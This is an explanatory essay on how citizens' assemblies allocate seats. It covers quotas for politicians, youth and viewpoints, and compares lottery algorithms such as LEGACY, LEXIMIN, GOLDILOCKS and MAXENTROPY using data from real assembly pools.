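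Politicians talked more than their share but did not dominate. Note-takers at the small discussion tables counted 560 contributions from citizens and 356 from politicians. Politicians therefore made 39 per cent of the contributions with a third of the seats, or about a quarter more per seat than citizens. Only 14 per cent of citizens' survey responses agreed that some participants dominated the discussion. A British experiment in 2015 ran one assembly with politicians and one without, and members complained more of domination in the mixed one. But the experiment lasted only two weekends, so members had less time to get used to each other.

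The greater worry is that politicians will act out of self-interest. In a survey before the discussion of the electoral system, 17 of the 24 citizens who responded favoured change, but only 3 of the 7 politicians did. By the end of the weekend, 5 of the 20 supporters had turned against reform, while 2 of the 11 opponents now supported it. Farrell and colleagues think the politicians probably influenced this result. The sample is too small to confirm that, but politicians had an obvious stake in the system that had elected them. The researchers recommend choosing politicians by lottery as well, and keeping mixed assemblies away from topics where politicians have a personal interest.

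It is also unclear whether the politicians' seats were necessary. Irish voters approved same-sex marriage in a referendum after the convention, but they also approved the recommendation of the later assembly on abortion, which had no politicians.

### A third of the seats for young Europeans

The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, held in 2021 and 2022, had four citizens' panels of 200 people each. People aged 16 to 25 got a third of the seats, though they made up only about an eighth of EU residents aged 16 and over. Per head, they had roughly three and a half times as many seats as older people. Small countries also got more seats than their share of the population would give them, as they do in the European Parliament.

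The usual argument for a high youth share is that young people will live longest with the results and have little power in ordinary politics. But extra seats can change which side has a majority. Suppose 70 per cent of young people and 45 per cent of older people support a proposal. If young people held an eighth of the seats, the panel would on average reject the proposal, with 48 per cent in favour. If they held a third, the panel would on average pass it, with 53 per cent in favour.

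That may be acceptable if the young have more at stake, but whether they do depends on the question. They probably do on climate change, though children under 16 have an even stronger claim there and got no seats. Older people have more at stake on hospital care or the treatment of current pensioners. So a fixed third for every topic is hard to justify by stake alone. Publishing votes by age group would at least let outsiders see whether the extra seats had decided the outcome.

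### One seat for nearly 80 million people

The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis came closer to allocating seats purely by population. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, the organisers used a NASA database of population density to draw 100 points on the map. More populated areas had a higher chance of selection, and a cap limited how many seats the largest countries could get. Near each point, a local organisation recruited several candidates, and a second lottery chose one of them to balance the whole assembly by gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

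The Global Assembly gave China and India 18 seats each, close to their shares of the world's population. Curato and colleagues found in the *Global Assembly Evaluation Report* that members also closely matched the world's population on the chosen features. About a third had never been to school or had left before the age of 12. Most lived on less than ten dollars a day, according to Participedia's *Global Assembly on the Climate & Ecological Crisis* (2022). The principle that each person counts equally, whatever their country's wealth or power, brought in people who are almost never present at climate negotiations.

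It also gave no seats to some of the places that climate change threatens most, including Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands. There was one seat for nearly 80 million people, so a country with 0.1% of the world's population would win a seat in about one draw in ten. Singapore, which is smaller than that, happened to win one, as did Ethiopia, which has about twenty times as many people. Curato and colleagues recommend guaranteeing places to the worst-affected areas in future. The 2021 assembly had members from 49 countries and territories. A second assembly in 2026, on food and climate, had 105 members from more than 60 countries, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, but its organisers still aimed to mirror the world's population, according to the same organisation's *The Civic Assembly*.

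### Is population share neutral?

Organisers often assume that allocating seats by population share needs no justification. Its advantage is that census figures leave them less room to favour a particular group. The alternatives all required somebody to pick a number, such as two Indigenous members, 33 politicians or a third of seats for the young, and none of those numbers follows from a general rule.

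But organisers who allocate seats by population share have to make choices too, starting with which population to count. British Columbia drew its members from registered voters aged 18 and over, while the EU panels started at 16. Organisers also have to define the categories. British Columbia treated everyone from 40 to 55 as a single group, so its assembly could have matched the population on age without seating anyone aged 40 to 49. And as the rounding example showed, two formulas that both aim at population share can give different results for whether a small group gets a seat.

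A deeper problem is that population share suits voting better than discussion, and members do both. If every person's interests count equally, giving some groups extra votes needs a strong reason. In discussion, the first member of a group usually adds more than the nineteenth, because the first may know things that nobody else in the room does. If 40 members sit at five tables of eight, a group with one member is missing from four tables. It would need five members, or 12.5 per cent of the seats, to have someone at each. The Irish Convention changed its tables from one meeting to the next, which lets more people hear from a lone member but does not give that member any allies.

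Organisers could instead invite people from small groups to speak as witnesses, without a vote. This keeps the vote proportional, but witnesses usually leave before the assembly members write their recommendations.

Population share is a sensible starting point, because anyone who wants more seats for a group then has to justify them. It gives everyone equal weight, however much the decision affects them. This is easy to defend when a country is choosing its voting system, since every voter will use it, but much harder to defend to Haitians when the question is how to respond to climate change, which affects them more than most people.

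## Giving seats to viewpoints instead of demographic groups

Quotas for age, region or education give seats to demographic groups and leave members' opinions mostly to chance. When a question depends on values, some theorists and organisers would give the seats to viewpoints instead. They would want a panel on assisted dying to include people who hold each of the main positions, whatever their age or region. Their case depends on three claims: that demographic features predict values poorly, that leaving out a viewpoint biases the result, and that organisers can measure viewpoints before they choose the panel.

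### How well demographics predict values

In *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, Kim and Zilinsky (2022) tried to predict how Americans had voted in presidential elections from 1952 to 2020, using only age, gender, race, education and income. They fitted statistical models to four-fifths of the respondents in a long-running election survey and tested them on the rest. On average the models got 63.9 per cent of votes right, where tossing a coin would get 50 per cent. Adding religion, marital status and several other features raised this only to 67.4 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed over the seven decades, although many people believe that American social groups have sorted themselves into opposing parties.

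Opinions on climate change follow a similar pattern. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (Hornsey, Harris and colleagues, 2016) combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries. Age, sex, race, income and education had only small links with belief in climate change. The link with political party was about twice as strong as any of these, and the links with values and ideologies were also stronger.

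In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how individuals would answer survey questions or judge whether a text was toxic. Telling the model a person's demographic features helped little, except in an American opinion survey where those features included political affiliation. Grouping people by short descriptions of their values gave better predictions than the best demographic grouping of similar size. The comparison slightly favors the value descriptions, though, because the researchers derived them from each person's earlier answers to the same kind of question.

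But Kenny found that in Britain, most of the demographic features associated with climate belief still had an effect, though a smaller one, after accounting for political identity, values and trust in experts. In World Values Survey data from many countries, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that country affected people's answers more than gender, age, education or income did. *DVMap* (2026) used the same survey but found that religion, income or occupation mattered more than country for some values. A world assembly will therefore capture some of the variation in values if it spreads its seats among countries, which a national assembly cannot do.

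A demographic feature can merit a quota even if it predicts individuals' views poorly. If one ethnic group leans strongly to one side of an issue, leaving it out will shift the panel's average view. But a panel can match the census on every feature and still differ considerably from the population in its values, as Kalayci and colleagues' simulated panels did on climate concern.

### When a viewpoint is missing

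The bias can change the result of a vote. Suppose the 15 per cent of the public who worry least about climate change all oppose a policy, and 55 per cent of everyone else supports it. The public as a whole would reject the policy by 53 to 47, but a panel without that 15 per cent would pass it.

Discussion may add to the bias. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written about group polarisation, the tendency of a group that leans one way to move further that way as it talks. Drawing on his work, the political scientists Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) conclude in *Discursive Representation* that opposing views need a strong presence from the start. Group polarisation is harder to demonstrate in a real assembly, because members also hear evidence, which can move them the same way.

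### Climate Assembly UK's quota on concern

The simplest way to give seats to viewpoints is to add a quota for attitudes. *Evaluation of CAUK*, the independent study of Climate Assembly UK, reports that most assemblies outside the UK don't do this. Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK to advise on how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Its 108 members met over six weekends in 2020.

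Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero* reports that Parliament wrote to 30,000 addresses and 1,748 people volunteered. Besides the usual questions about age, gender, ethnicity, education and where they lived, the volunteers had to answer "How concerned, if at all, are you about climate change". The polling company Ipsos MORI had asked the public the same question in July 2019, and the organisers used its results as their targets.

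| Answer | Share of UK public | Seats in exact proportion | Actual seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 51.8% | 55.9 | 53 |
| Fairly concerned | 33.2% | 35.9 | 35 |
| Not very concerned | 9.3% | 10.0 | 16 |
| Not at all concerned | 5.1% | 5.5 | 3 |
| Other | 0.6% | 0.6 | 1 |

Climate Assembly UK gave people with little or no concern about climate change about three more seats than their share, in case some dropped out. People who were "not very concerned" exceeded their share by more than that. People who were not concerned at all, the group furthest from the majority, got about half of their share, probably because too few of them had volunteered.

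The demographic quotas alone would probably not have balanced members' levels of concern. *After Climate Assembly UK*, by Elstub, Carrick and Allan, reports that members' concern before the assembly had no statistically significant relationship with their age, gender, ethnicity or education. With fewer than 100 respondents, the survey could have missed a modest relationship, but the result fits what Hornsey and colleagues found.

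Concern about climate change was less clearly the right thing to measure. The assembly had to decide how to reach net zero, and two very concerned people can disagree about whether to tax flights or who should pay for new boilers. Hornsey and colleagues found that belief in climate change was fairly strongly linked to putting the environment before the economy in general, less strongly to support for specific policies, and least strongly to support for a price on carbon. So the quota guarded well against filling the assembly with climate activists, but it only loosely tracked the values behind the assembly's choices.

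It also did not stop opinion from moving. The share of members who were very concerned about climate change rose from 46 per cent at the start to 56 per cent at the end and 74 per cent in September 2022, while the share among the public barely changed. Because nearly nine in ten members were already concerned, group polarisation would produce a shift like this, but so would learning about the subject.

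### A chamber of discourses

Dryzek and Niemeyer depart further from ordinary quotas by proposing to represent discourses, or shared ways of making sense of an issue. A discourse includes assumptions about who can act, what motivates them and which comparisons are apt. People who hold one discourse on crime, for example, see offenders as weighing costs and benefits and favour deterrence, while people who hold another focus on the social causes of crime and favour social policy. Two women of the same age and income can hold different discourses, and one person can hold several. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a government employee who prefers one party on moral grounds but votes for another to protect her job, so her vote reflects only part of her thinking.

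In a Chamber of Discourses, every discourse relevant to the issue would have articulate speakers, regardless of how many people hold it. Dryzek and Niemeyer argue that policies improve when people criticise them from all directions, and that a criticism can be useful even if hardly anyone shares it. The Catholic Church once appointed a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints for roughly this reason.

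They also think the chamber could be small, with perhaps 15 to 20 members, since most issues involve only a few discourses. A lottery is unreliable at that size, because a discourse held by 5 per cent of the public would be missing from more than a third of random panels of 20.

To find the discourses and their speakers, they suggest a technique called Q methodology:

1. Researchers collect several hundred statements about the issue from sources such as discussion groups, newspaper letters and talk radio, and pick 35 to 60 that cover the range.
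2. Several hundred randomly chosen people each sort the statements from "most agree" to "most disagree". This is the Q-sort.
3. Researchers use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns that many people's answers share, to reduce the sorts to a few typical ones. They treat each typical sort as a discourse.
4. They calculate how closely each person's sort matches each discourse, with 100 as a perfect match, and invite the people who match best.

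A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses: continued faith in democracy despite the chaos of the time, regret over the end of the Soviet Union, and support for economic development under a disciplined autocracy. The best match for the democratic discourse, with a score of 70, was a public relations manager who called herself a liberal. Two people tied for the autocratic one with scores of 60: a student who described herself as a nonpartisan atheist, and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics. An organizer filling quotas for age or occupation would have had no reason to treat those two as speakers for the same view.

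The people who best match a discourse may also be unusual, because most people mix several. Dryzek and Niemeyer admit that picking them can look like selecting for extremism. One remedy they propose, but had not tested, is to have strong adherents present their cases to a second group, whose members each sympathise with more than one discourse, and let that group judge.

It is harder to say how such a chamber should decide. Suppose 80 per cent of the public holds one discourse and 10 per cent holds each of two others. If all three have equal seats, speakers for the two smaller discourses can together outvote speakers for the largest. Dryzek and Niemeyer reject vetoes but otherwise leave the decision rule open. They would consider giving a chamber final authority in international affairs, where no elected body exists. Equal seats seem much easier to defend in a chamber that only sets out the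 arguments and leaves the vote to others.

### The moral parliament

Philosophers have used seats for viewpoints to work out what a single person should do when unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009) proposed that the person imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

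Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent confidence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that the welfare of vertebrates such as pigs also matters, 10 per cent that the welfare of all animals matters, including clams, and 20 per cent that eating pork is always wrong. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. If she follows the theory she finds most credible, she eats the pie, although she is 60 per cent confident that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry. Few delegates would choose it first, but none would object strongly, whereas the pie and the linguine would each seem seriously wrong to some.

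The main rival approach scores every option according to every theory, weights the scores by confidence in each theory and adds them up. This requires a single scale for theories that may have nothing in common. It also means that a theory that implies enormous stakes everywhere, such as one that makes killing an insect as bad as killing a person, can dominate decisions even if the decision-maker thinks it is almost certainly false. In the parliament, a theory's power depends on its number of delegates, so it gains no extra influence overall by implying that every decision has enormous stakes.

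Under ordinary voting, a theory with more than half of the delegates would always win, so its delegates would never have to bargain. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest proportional-chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose one theory has 60 delegates and favours option A, and another has 40 and favours option B. Each theory scores the outcomes on its own scale from 0 to 100.

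| Outcome | Score from the theory with 60 delegates | Score from the theory with 40 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 100 |
| Lottery: 60% chance of A, 40% of B | 60 | 40 |
| Compromise | 80 | 70 |

If all the delegates vote for their favourites, the lottery decides the outcome. Delegates for both theories prefer the compromise to the lottery, so all 100 vote for it and it is certain to win. Under majority voting, the larger group would have passed A. Group size still matters, because the larger group can refuse any compromise that it scores below 60, while the smaller group has to accept anything above 40.

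A lottery will occasionally pick an option that almost everyone rejects. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but then the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon realize this, but the delegates are imaginary, so they can be assumed not to know. This method is worse for minorities than a real lottery. If no compromise suits both sides in the example, A wins and the 40 delegates get nothing.

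Bostrom called the model a metaphor that was not exactly correct and "a bit under-determined". Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying it might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) later developed a version based on bargaining theory, the mathematical study of how parties with conflicting aims reach agreements.

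Majority preferences in the model can also form a cycle. If three equally credible theories rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A parliament that takes decisions one at a time can also make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series that was available. Making all of life's decisions in a single session would solve this, but nobody could work out the outcome.

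### Labels, lists and abhorrent views

People can misreport their attitudes to win a scarce seat, and organisers cannot check an opinion as they can check an age. At Climate Assembly UK, 19 of the 108 members said at recruitment that they had little or no concern about climate change. In a survey on the first evening, only 11 of roughly 94 respondents said so. Some of the 19 may have skipped the survey, changed their minds or answered falsely at recruitment.

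People chosen for their opinions may also feel obliged to keep them. This risk seems small with an attitude quota, since members attend as individuals and nobody asks them to speak for the unconcerned. It is more serious in a Chamber of Discourses. Dryzek and Niemeyer sensibly allow speakers to change their minds if they can justify the change in terms that make sense within their original discourse. An environmentalist who used to defend nature for its own sake and now talks only of its economic benefits might fail that test, though the only sanction would be criticism.

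The list of viewpoints is the weakest part of the proposal. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite a historical study of American environmental politics that lists seven environmental discourses and one opposed to environmentalism. If each discourse got equal seats, the environmental side would hold seven-eighths of the chamber only because a historian divided it more finely. The moral parliament avoids this problem by allocating delegates in proportion to confidence. A person with 90 per cent confidence in utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximise welfare, gives it 90 delegates out of 100 whether they count it as one theory or ten. Real assemblies could also allocate seats proportionally, but they would then lose the equal hearing that Dryzek and Niemeyer want.

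Some questions may have no good short list of viewpoints. Sorensen and colleagues found that sorting people into eight groups predicted their answers to a political opinion survey about as well as describing each person's values individually. For a large set of moral judgements, the eight groups did much worse than the individual descriptions. That could reflect a flaw in their method, as they acknowledge, or mean that moral disagreements don't fall into a few camps.

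Dryzek and Niemeyer recognise the danger of handing power to an "unaccountable social scientific elite". They suggest using statements from ordinary political talk, letting citizens help choose them, and asking the proposed speakers whether the description of their discourse fits. They also note that demographic quotas rest on social scientists' theories about which features matter. That is true, but people don't need to understand factor analysis to debate an age quota.

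Finally, a speaker for a racist discourse could get a seat, since Dryzek and Niemeyer would include every relevant discourse regardless of its popularity. They expect good discussion to weaken badly informed positions, and a seat would bring no veto. This may not reassure a member of the targeted group who has to deliberate alongside that speaker. Proportional seats would keep such speakers few, but if the assembly actually decided by a proportional-chances lottery, five members out of 100 would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting their way. Organisers can rule out proposals that violate basic rights before anyone takes a seat, though they then have to defend how they decided which proposals do.

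## How the lottery picks a panel from the volunteers

After organisers set quotas for age groups, regions or opinions, they have to choose a panel of volunteers that meets all of them. Many use a computer program to do this. Different programs can fill the same quotas from the same pool but give a particular volunteer very different chances of a seat.

### The selection problem

The organisers start with a pool of n volunteers, k seats, and a quota for each category, such as 19 to 21 women. A valid panel is any group of k volunteers that meets every quota. A selection method gives each valid panel P a probability D(P), so that the probabilities add up to 1, and then draws one panel. The selection probability of volunteer i is:

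π(i) = the sum of D(P) over all valid panels P that include i

Every panel has k members, so the volunteers' selection probabilities always add up to k. In the lecture *Sortition*, Procaccia (2025) describes a lottery as a way of dividing that total among the volunteers. If it were divided equally, each of the n volunteers would have a k/n chance of being selected.

Quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection. Suppose the pool has eight graduates and two people without degrees, and the quotas give each group two of the four seats. Both non-graduates are certain of a seat, while each graduate has a 25 per cent chance. No program can change this, because every valid panel includes both non-graduates.

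The inequality disappears if one counts everyone who was invited. If the organisers invited 100 graduates and 100 non-graduates, each group got two seats for its 100 invitations. The quotas achieved this by giving volunteers from the two groups different chances of selection.

Even when equal chances are possible, a selection method can fail to give people equal chances. Suppose a panel of two must have one woman and one man, one of them young and the other old. The pool has one young woman, one old man, three old women and three young men. The young woman can serve only with the old man, while any of the three old women can serve with any of the three young men, so there are 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 valid panels.

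If the organisers drew one of the ten panels at random, the young woman and the old man would each have a 10 per cent chance of being chosen, because they are on only one panel. The other six people are each on three panels, so they would each have a 30 per cent chance. To give everyone a 25 per cent chance, the organisers would have to draw the panel with the young woman and the old man a quarter of the time, and split the other three-quarters evenly among the other nine panels.

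Quotas can also interact so that adding a seat reduces a volunteer's chance of selection. Suppose a panel must have exactly one nurse and exactly one renter, and the pool consists of a nurse who owns her home, a renter who is not a nurse, and a nurse who rents. If there is one seat, the nurse who rents is certain to get it. If there are two, the only valid panel is the other two people, so the extra seat excludes her, as in the Alabama paradox. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, prove that no selection method can rule this out.

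Anyone can work out a fair lottery by hand when there are only ten valid panels, but a real assembly has too many possible panels to list. There are about 10^176 ways to choose 110 people from a pool of 1,727 before applying any quotas. Flanigan and colleagues show that deciding whether a valid panel exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case.

### LEGACY: filling the seats one by one

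Until about 2020, organisers mostly settled for finding any valid panel. LEGACY is the researchers' name for the program that the Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit that recruits assemblies, used at the time. It works in rounds:

1. For each category, it calculates the need: the number of seats still missing from the lower limit, divided by the number of volunteers left in that category.
2. It draws one person at random from the category with the greatest need.
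3. If a category has now reached its upper limit, it removes everyone else in that category from the pool.
4. It repeats these steps until the panel is full. If it runs out of people, or the full panel breaks a quota, it starts again from the beginning.

Other organisations used similar methods. Nexus, a German institute, drew people from the whole pool and, once a category was full, dropped the remaining volunteers in it. The Canadian firm MASS LBP drew one labelled ball for each feature, such as gender or ethnicity, then looked for a volunteer who matched every label drawn.

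LEGACY happens to give everyone a 25 per cent chance of selection in the eight-person pool above, but none of its steps checks anyone's chances. Flanigan and colleagues constructed a case in which it performs badly. A panel of 200 needs at least 99 women, 99 men, 99 liberals and 99 conservatives. The pool has 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman. Everyone could have a 10 per cent chance of selection, because 100 women and 100 men drawn at random would always meet the quotas.

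But LEGACY starts with the liberals, who have the greatest need because there are only 999 of them, and draws a liberal woman. Men then have the greatest need, so it draws a conservative man. It keeps alternating between the two groups for the first 198 seats. The conservative woman is neither liberal nor a man, so she can be drawn only for one of the last two seats. Her chance is at most about 0.2 per cent and can be zero, depending on how the program breaks ties.

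### LEXIMIN: raising the lowest chance first

LEXIMIN, which Flanigan and colleagues introduced, works out the whole lottery before it draws anyone. It chooses the probabilities D(P) that make the lowest selection probability in the pool as high as possible. Among the lotteries that achieve this, it maximises the second-lowest probability, then the third-lowest, and so on. In the eight-person pool, it gives everyone a 25 per cent chance of selection.

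LEXIMIN also guarantees a chance of at least 1/n to every volunteer who fits on at least one valid panel. Organisers could achieve this guarantee by picking one such volunteer at random and then seating a valid panel that includes that person. LEXIMIN's lowest chance is always at least as high as this method's.

The program avoids listing every panel by using a technique called column generation. This relies on a mathematical result that some fairest lottery needs no more than n + 1 different panels, however many valid ones exist. The program finds a suitable set step by step:

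1. It starts with one or a few valid panels.
2. It calculates the fairest lottery that uses only those panels.
3. It gives each volunteer a weight that reflects how much a higher chance for that person would improve the result, and searches for the valid panel with the greatest total weight.
4. If that panel would improve the lottery, it adds the panel and goes back to step 2. If not, the current lottery is provably the fairest.

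In the eight-person pool, the program might start with a panel of the young woman and the old man. The other six people have no chance yet, so it adds three more panels, one at a time, each pairing a different old woman with a different young man. It then gives each of the four panels a probability of 25 per cent, so each person also has a 25 per cent chance of being chosen. The program can stop there without considering the other six possible panels.

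The search in step 3 is the hard part, but commercial software for such problems usually handles it well. The software also detects immediately when no valid panel exists, and LEXIMIN then suggests the smallest change to the quotas that would allow one. LEGACY would keep restarting until someone stopped it. Impossible quotas do occur in practice. The Center for Climate Assemblies set exact targets for one of its panels that its pool could not meet simultaneously.

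### Ten real pools

Flanigan and colleagues compared the two programs on the pools of ten real assemblies, recruited by six organisations in Europe and North America. They ran LEGACY 10,000 times on each pool to estimate each volunteer's chance of selection, and used the exact probabilities for LEXIMIN. Six of the pools show the range of results.

| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
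|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

LEXIMIN was bound to do better in this comparison because it is designed to maximise the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers. The main finding is the size of the gap. In nine of the ten pools, LEGACY almost never picked some volunteers, although the quotas did not require this. The exception was the pool of 70, whose quotas were loose.

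In the median pool, 46 per cent of volunteers had a lower chance of selection under LEGACY than the lowest chance anyone had under LEXIMIN. LEXIMIN also produced a lower Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that it does not directly optimise. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same chance and approaches 1 when a few people have nearly all of it. In the nine pools with tighter quotas, the reduction was between 5 and 16 percentage points.

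The volunteers whom LEGACY neglected tended to have many features that were overrepresented in the pool. Such people are more likely to volunteer, but Flanigan and colleagues calculated that this can't make up for their lower chance of selection. In the median pool, the average chance of selection was more than 100 times the lowest, so the neglected people would have had to accept invitations more than 100 times as often as the average person. Since 2 to 5 per cent of people usually accept, that would require an acceptance rate of well over 100 per cent.

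The pool of 1,727 volunteers came from Climate Assembly UK, according to Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. (The assembly's own report gives slightly different figures.) LEXIMIN's lowest chance of selection was 2.6 per cent, compared with an average of 6.4 per cent, and education alone explains most of the difference. Scientific American reports that 63 per cent of the volunteers had the highest level of education, compared with 27 per cent of the public. If the quota matched the public exactly, about 1,090 highly educated volunteers were competing for about 30 seats. Their average chance would then have been 2.7 per cent, so the lowest chance could hardly have been higher than 2.6 per cent.

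By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had switched to LEXIMIN and used it to select more than 40 panels, including Jersey's jury on assisted dying.

### GOLDILOCKS: avoiding very high chances too

LEXIMIN doesn't limit the highest chances of selection, so it will make one person almost certain of a seat if that slightly raises the lowest chance. This rewards anyone who falsely claims a rare combination of features. A program could instead minimise the highest chance, but such programs often leave many volunteers with no chance.

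Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, proposed a compromise called GOLDILOCKS. It also uses column generation, but looks for the lottery with the lowest value of:

(highest chance ÷ average chance) + γ × (average chance ÷ lowest chance)

The number γ sets how much low chances matter compared with high ones, and Baharav and Flanigan mostly set it to 1. Perfect equality then scores 2, the best possible.

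A larger version of the two-seat example shows the difference. The panel still needs one woman and one man, one young and one old. The pool now has one young woman, nine old men, five old women and five young men, so the average chance of selection is 10 per cent. The nine old men can serve only with the young woman, so each has a ninth of her chance.

| Method | The young woman | Each old man | Each old woman or young man |
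|---|---|---|---|
| LEGACY | 16.7% | 1.9% | 16.7% |
| Random draw from all valid panels | 26.5% | 2.9% | 14.7% |
| GOLDILOCKS | 30.0% | 3.3% | 14.0% |
| LEXIMIN | 64.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

LEXIMIN gives the old men more than twice the chance they have under GOLDILOCKS, but only by giving the young woman a 64 per cent chance. Under GOLDILOCKS, her chance is three times the average and theirs is a third of it. Which method is fairer depends on whether her 64 per cent chance wrongs anyone. It doesn't reduce the old men's chances, which rise with hers, but it halves those of the ten old women and young men.

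No program can lower a volunteer's chance of selection if the quotas force it to be high, as they did for the two non-graduates who were certain of a seat. Where the quotas leave room to choose, the trade-off between raising the lowest chance and reducing the highest seems milder in real pools than in this example. Baharav and Flanigan found that in most of the real pools they tested, GOLDILOCKS came close to both the highest possible minimum chance and the lowest possible maximum.

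### The same chances can hide different panels

LEGACY's faults are visible in each volunteer's chance of selection, but a lottery can be poor even if everyone has the same chance. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carol and Dev volunteer for two seats, with no quotas. The organisers could toss a coin and seat Ana and Ben on heads or Carol and Dev on tails, or they could draw one of the six possible pairs at random. Either way, each person has a 50 per cent chance of a seat.

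With the coin toss, however, Ana and Carol never serve together, while in the draw from six pairs they do one time in six. Flanigan and Volić call the chance that two people serve together their joint selection probability, and point out that it is not determined by each person's individual probability of being selected.

This matters when people who always serve together have something in common. If Ana and Ben rent their homes while Carol and Dev own theirs, the coin toss always produces a panel of only renters or only owners. The draw from six pairs produces a panel with one renter and one owner two-thirds of the time. For an assembly on housing, the second lottery is clearly better, even though each person has the same chance of being chosen in both.

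Column generation tends to produce lotteries like the coin toss, because it stops as soon as the individual chances are right. In the eight-person pool it needed only four panels, so the first old woman always served with the first young man and never with the other two. For Climate Assembly UK, it would need at most 1,728 of a vast number of possible panels. Which panels end up in the lottery depends on software details that no organiser chose or could easily defend.

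Entropy measures how widely a lottery spreads its probability over panels:

H(D) = −(the sum of D(P) × log₂ D(P) over all valid panels P)

The coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the draw from six pairs has 2.58 bits. In the eight-person pool, the four-panel lottery has 2 bits. A lottery over all ten panels that keeps each person's chance of selection the same has 3.19 bits. Making all ten panels equally likely gives 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten panels.

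### MAXENTROPY: drawing from every valid panel

*Maximally Random Sortition* introduces a program called MAXENTROPY that gives every valid panel the same probability. The idea is simple to explain to the public. Organisers could draw k volunteers at random, check whether they meet all the quotas, and if not, put everyone back and draw again. With a real pool this could take far too long to be practical, so MAXENTROPY reaches the same result by counting.

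The program goes through the volunteers one at a time and counts how many valid panels are possible with and without each person. In the eight-person pool, the young woman is on one of ten valid panels, so the program seats her with a probability of one in ten. If it does not seat her, nine panels remain. The first old woman is on three of them, so her probability is one in three. The program continues until the panel is complete, and each of the ten panels is equally likely.

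When too many quotas make the counting unmanageable, the program counts only the panels that meet some of them, draws one, and redraws until the panel also meets the rest. The researchers tried it on 86 real pools, mostly from Britain, Canada and Australia, and it found a panel for 78 of them. The eight pools where it failed all had quotas on at least eight features.

Giving every panel the same probability can leave some people more likely to be chosen than others, as in the eight-person pool. The researchers therefore built a second version, FAIRMAXENTROPY, which aims to give each person a chance of selection that the organisers specify, such as the one from LEXIMIN. Among all the lotteries with those chances, it searches for the one with the highest entropy.

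It does this by giving each volunteer a weight and making each panel's probability proportional to the product of its members' weights. In the eight-person pool, the young woman would get a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of 1. Her panel would then be three times as likely as each of the other nine. Its probability would be 3/12, or 25 per cent, which gives everyone an equal chance again. In larger pools, the program has to find the weights by trial and error, drawing many panels and adjusting the weights of people who are picked too often or too rarely.

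### Results from 86 pools

Forty-seven of the 86 pools were manageable enough to compare the fairness of four methods.

| Method | Average Gini coefficient | Lowest chance, average pool | Lowest chance, median pool | Highest chance, average pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGACY | 0.505 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 87.6% |
| MAXENTROPY | 0.478 | 3.4% | 0.8% | 90.9% |
| GOLDILOCKS | 0.443 | 7.7% | 5.0% | 95.8% |
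| LEXIMIN | 0.441 | 8.0% | 5.2% | 97.5% |

The methods rank in the same order as in the pool with nine old men, for both the lowest and the highest chances of selection. MAXENTROPY is fairer than LEGACY, but in the median pool its least likely volunteer has less than a sixth of the chance LEXIMIN would give. GOLDILOCKS hardly differs from LEXIMIN here. In the median pool, at least one volunteer is virtually certain of a seat under every method, so the quotas often leave GOLDILOCKS little room to lower the highest chance.

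The researchers also looked at how features combined within panels, which separate quotas for each feature do not control. In 39 pools, they counted how many different full combinations of features each panel contained and converted the counts to a common scale. MAXENTROPY scored 0.914, LEGACY 0.908, and LEXIMIN with column generation 0.823. But FAIRMAXENTROPY scored 0.910 when it aimed for LEXIMIN's individual chances, so LEXIMIN's aim of raising low chances does not explain its lower score. Column generation searches for the panels with the greatest total weight, and the researchers suspect that these tend to be less diverse than average.

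They count the weaker correlation between features in MAXENTROPY's panels as another advantage. A panel with more combinations of features is more varied, but it may not resemble the public more closely, because features are correlated in the population too. Older people, for instance, are often less likely to have a degree. In the Climate Assembly UK pool, Flanigan and colleagues found that both LEGACY and LEXIMIN tended to produce panels whose features were less correlated than the public's. Under both programs, the panel share of a few two-feature combinations differed from their population share by more than 15 percentage points.

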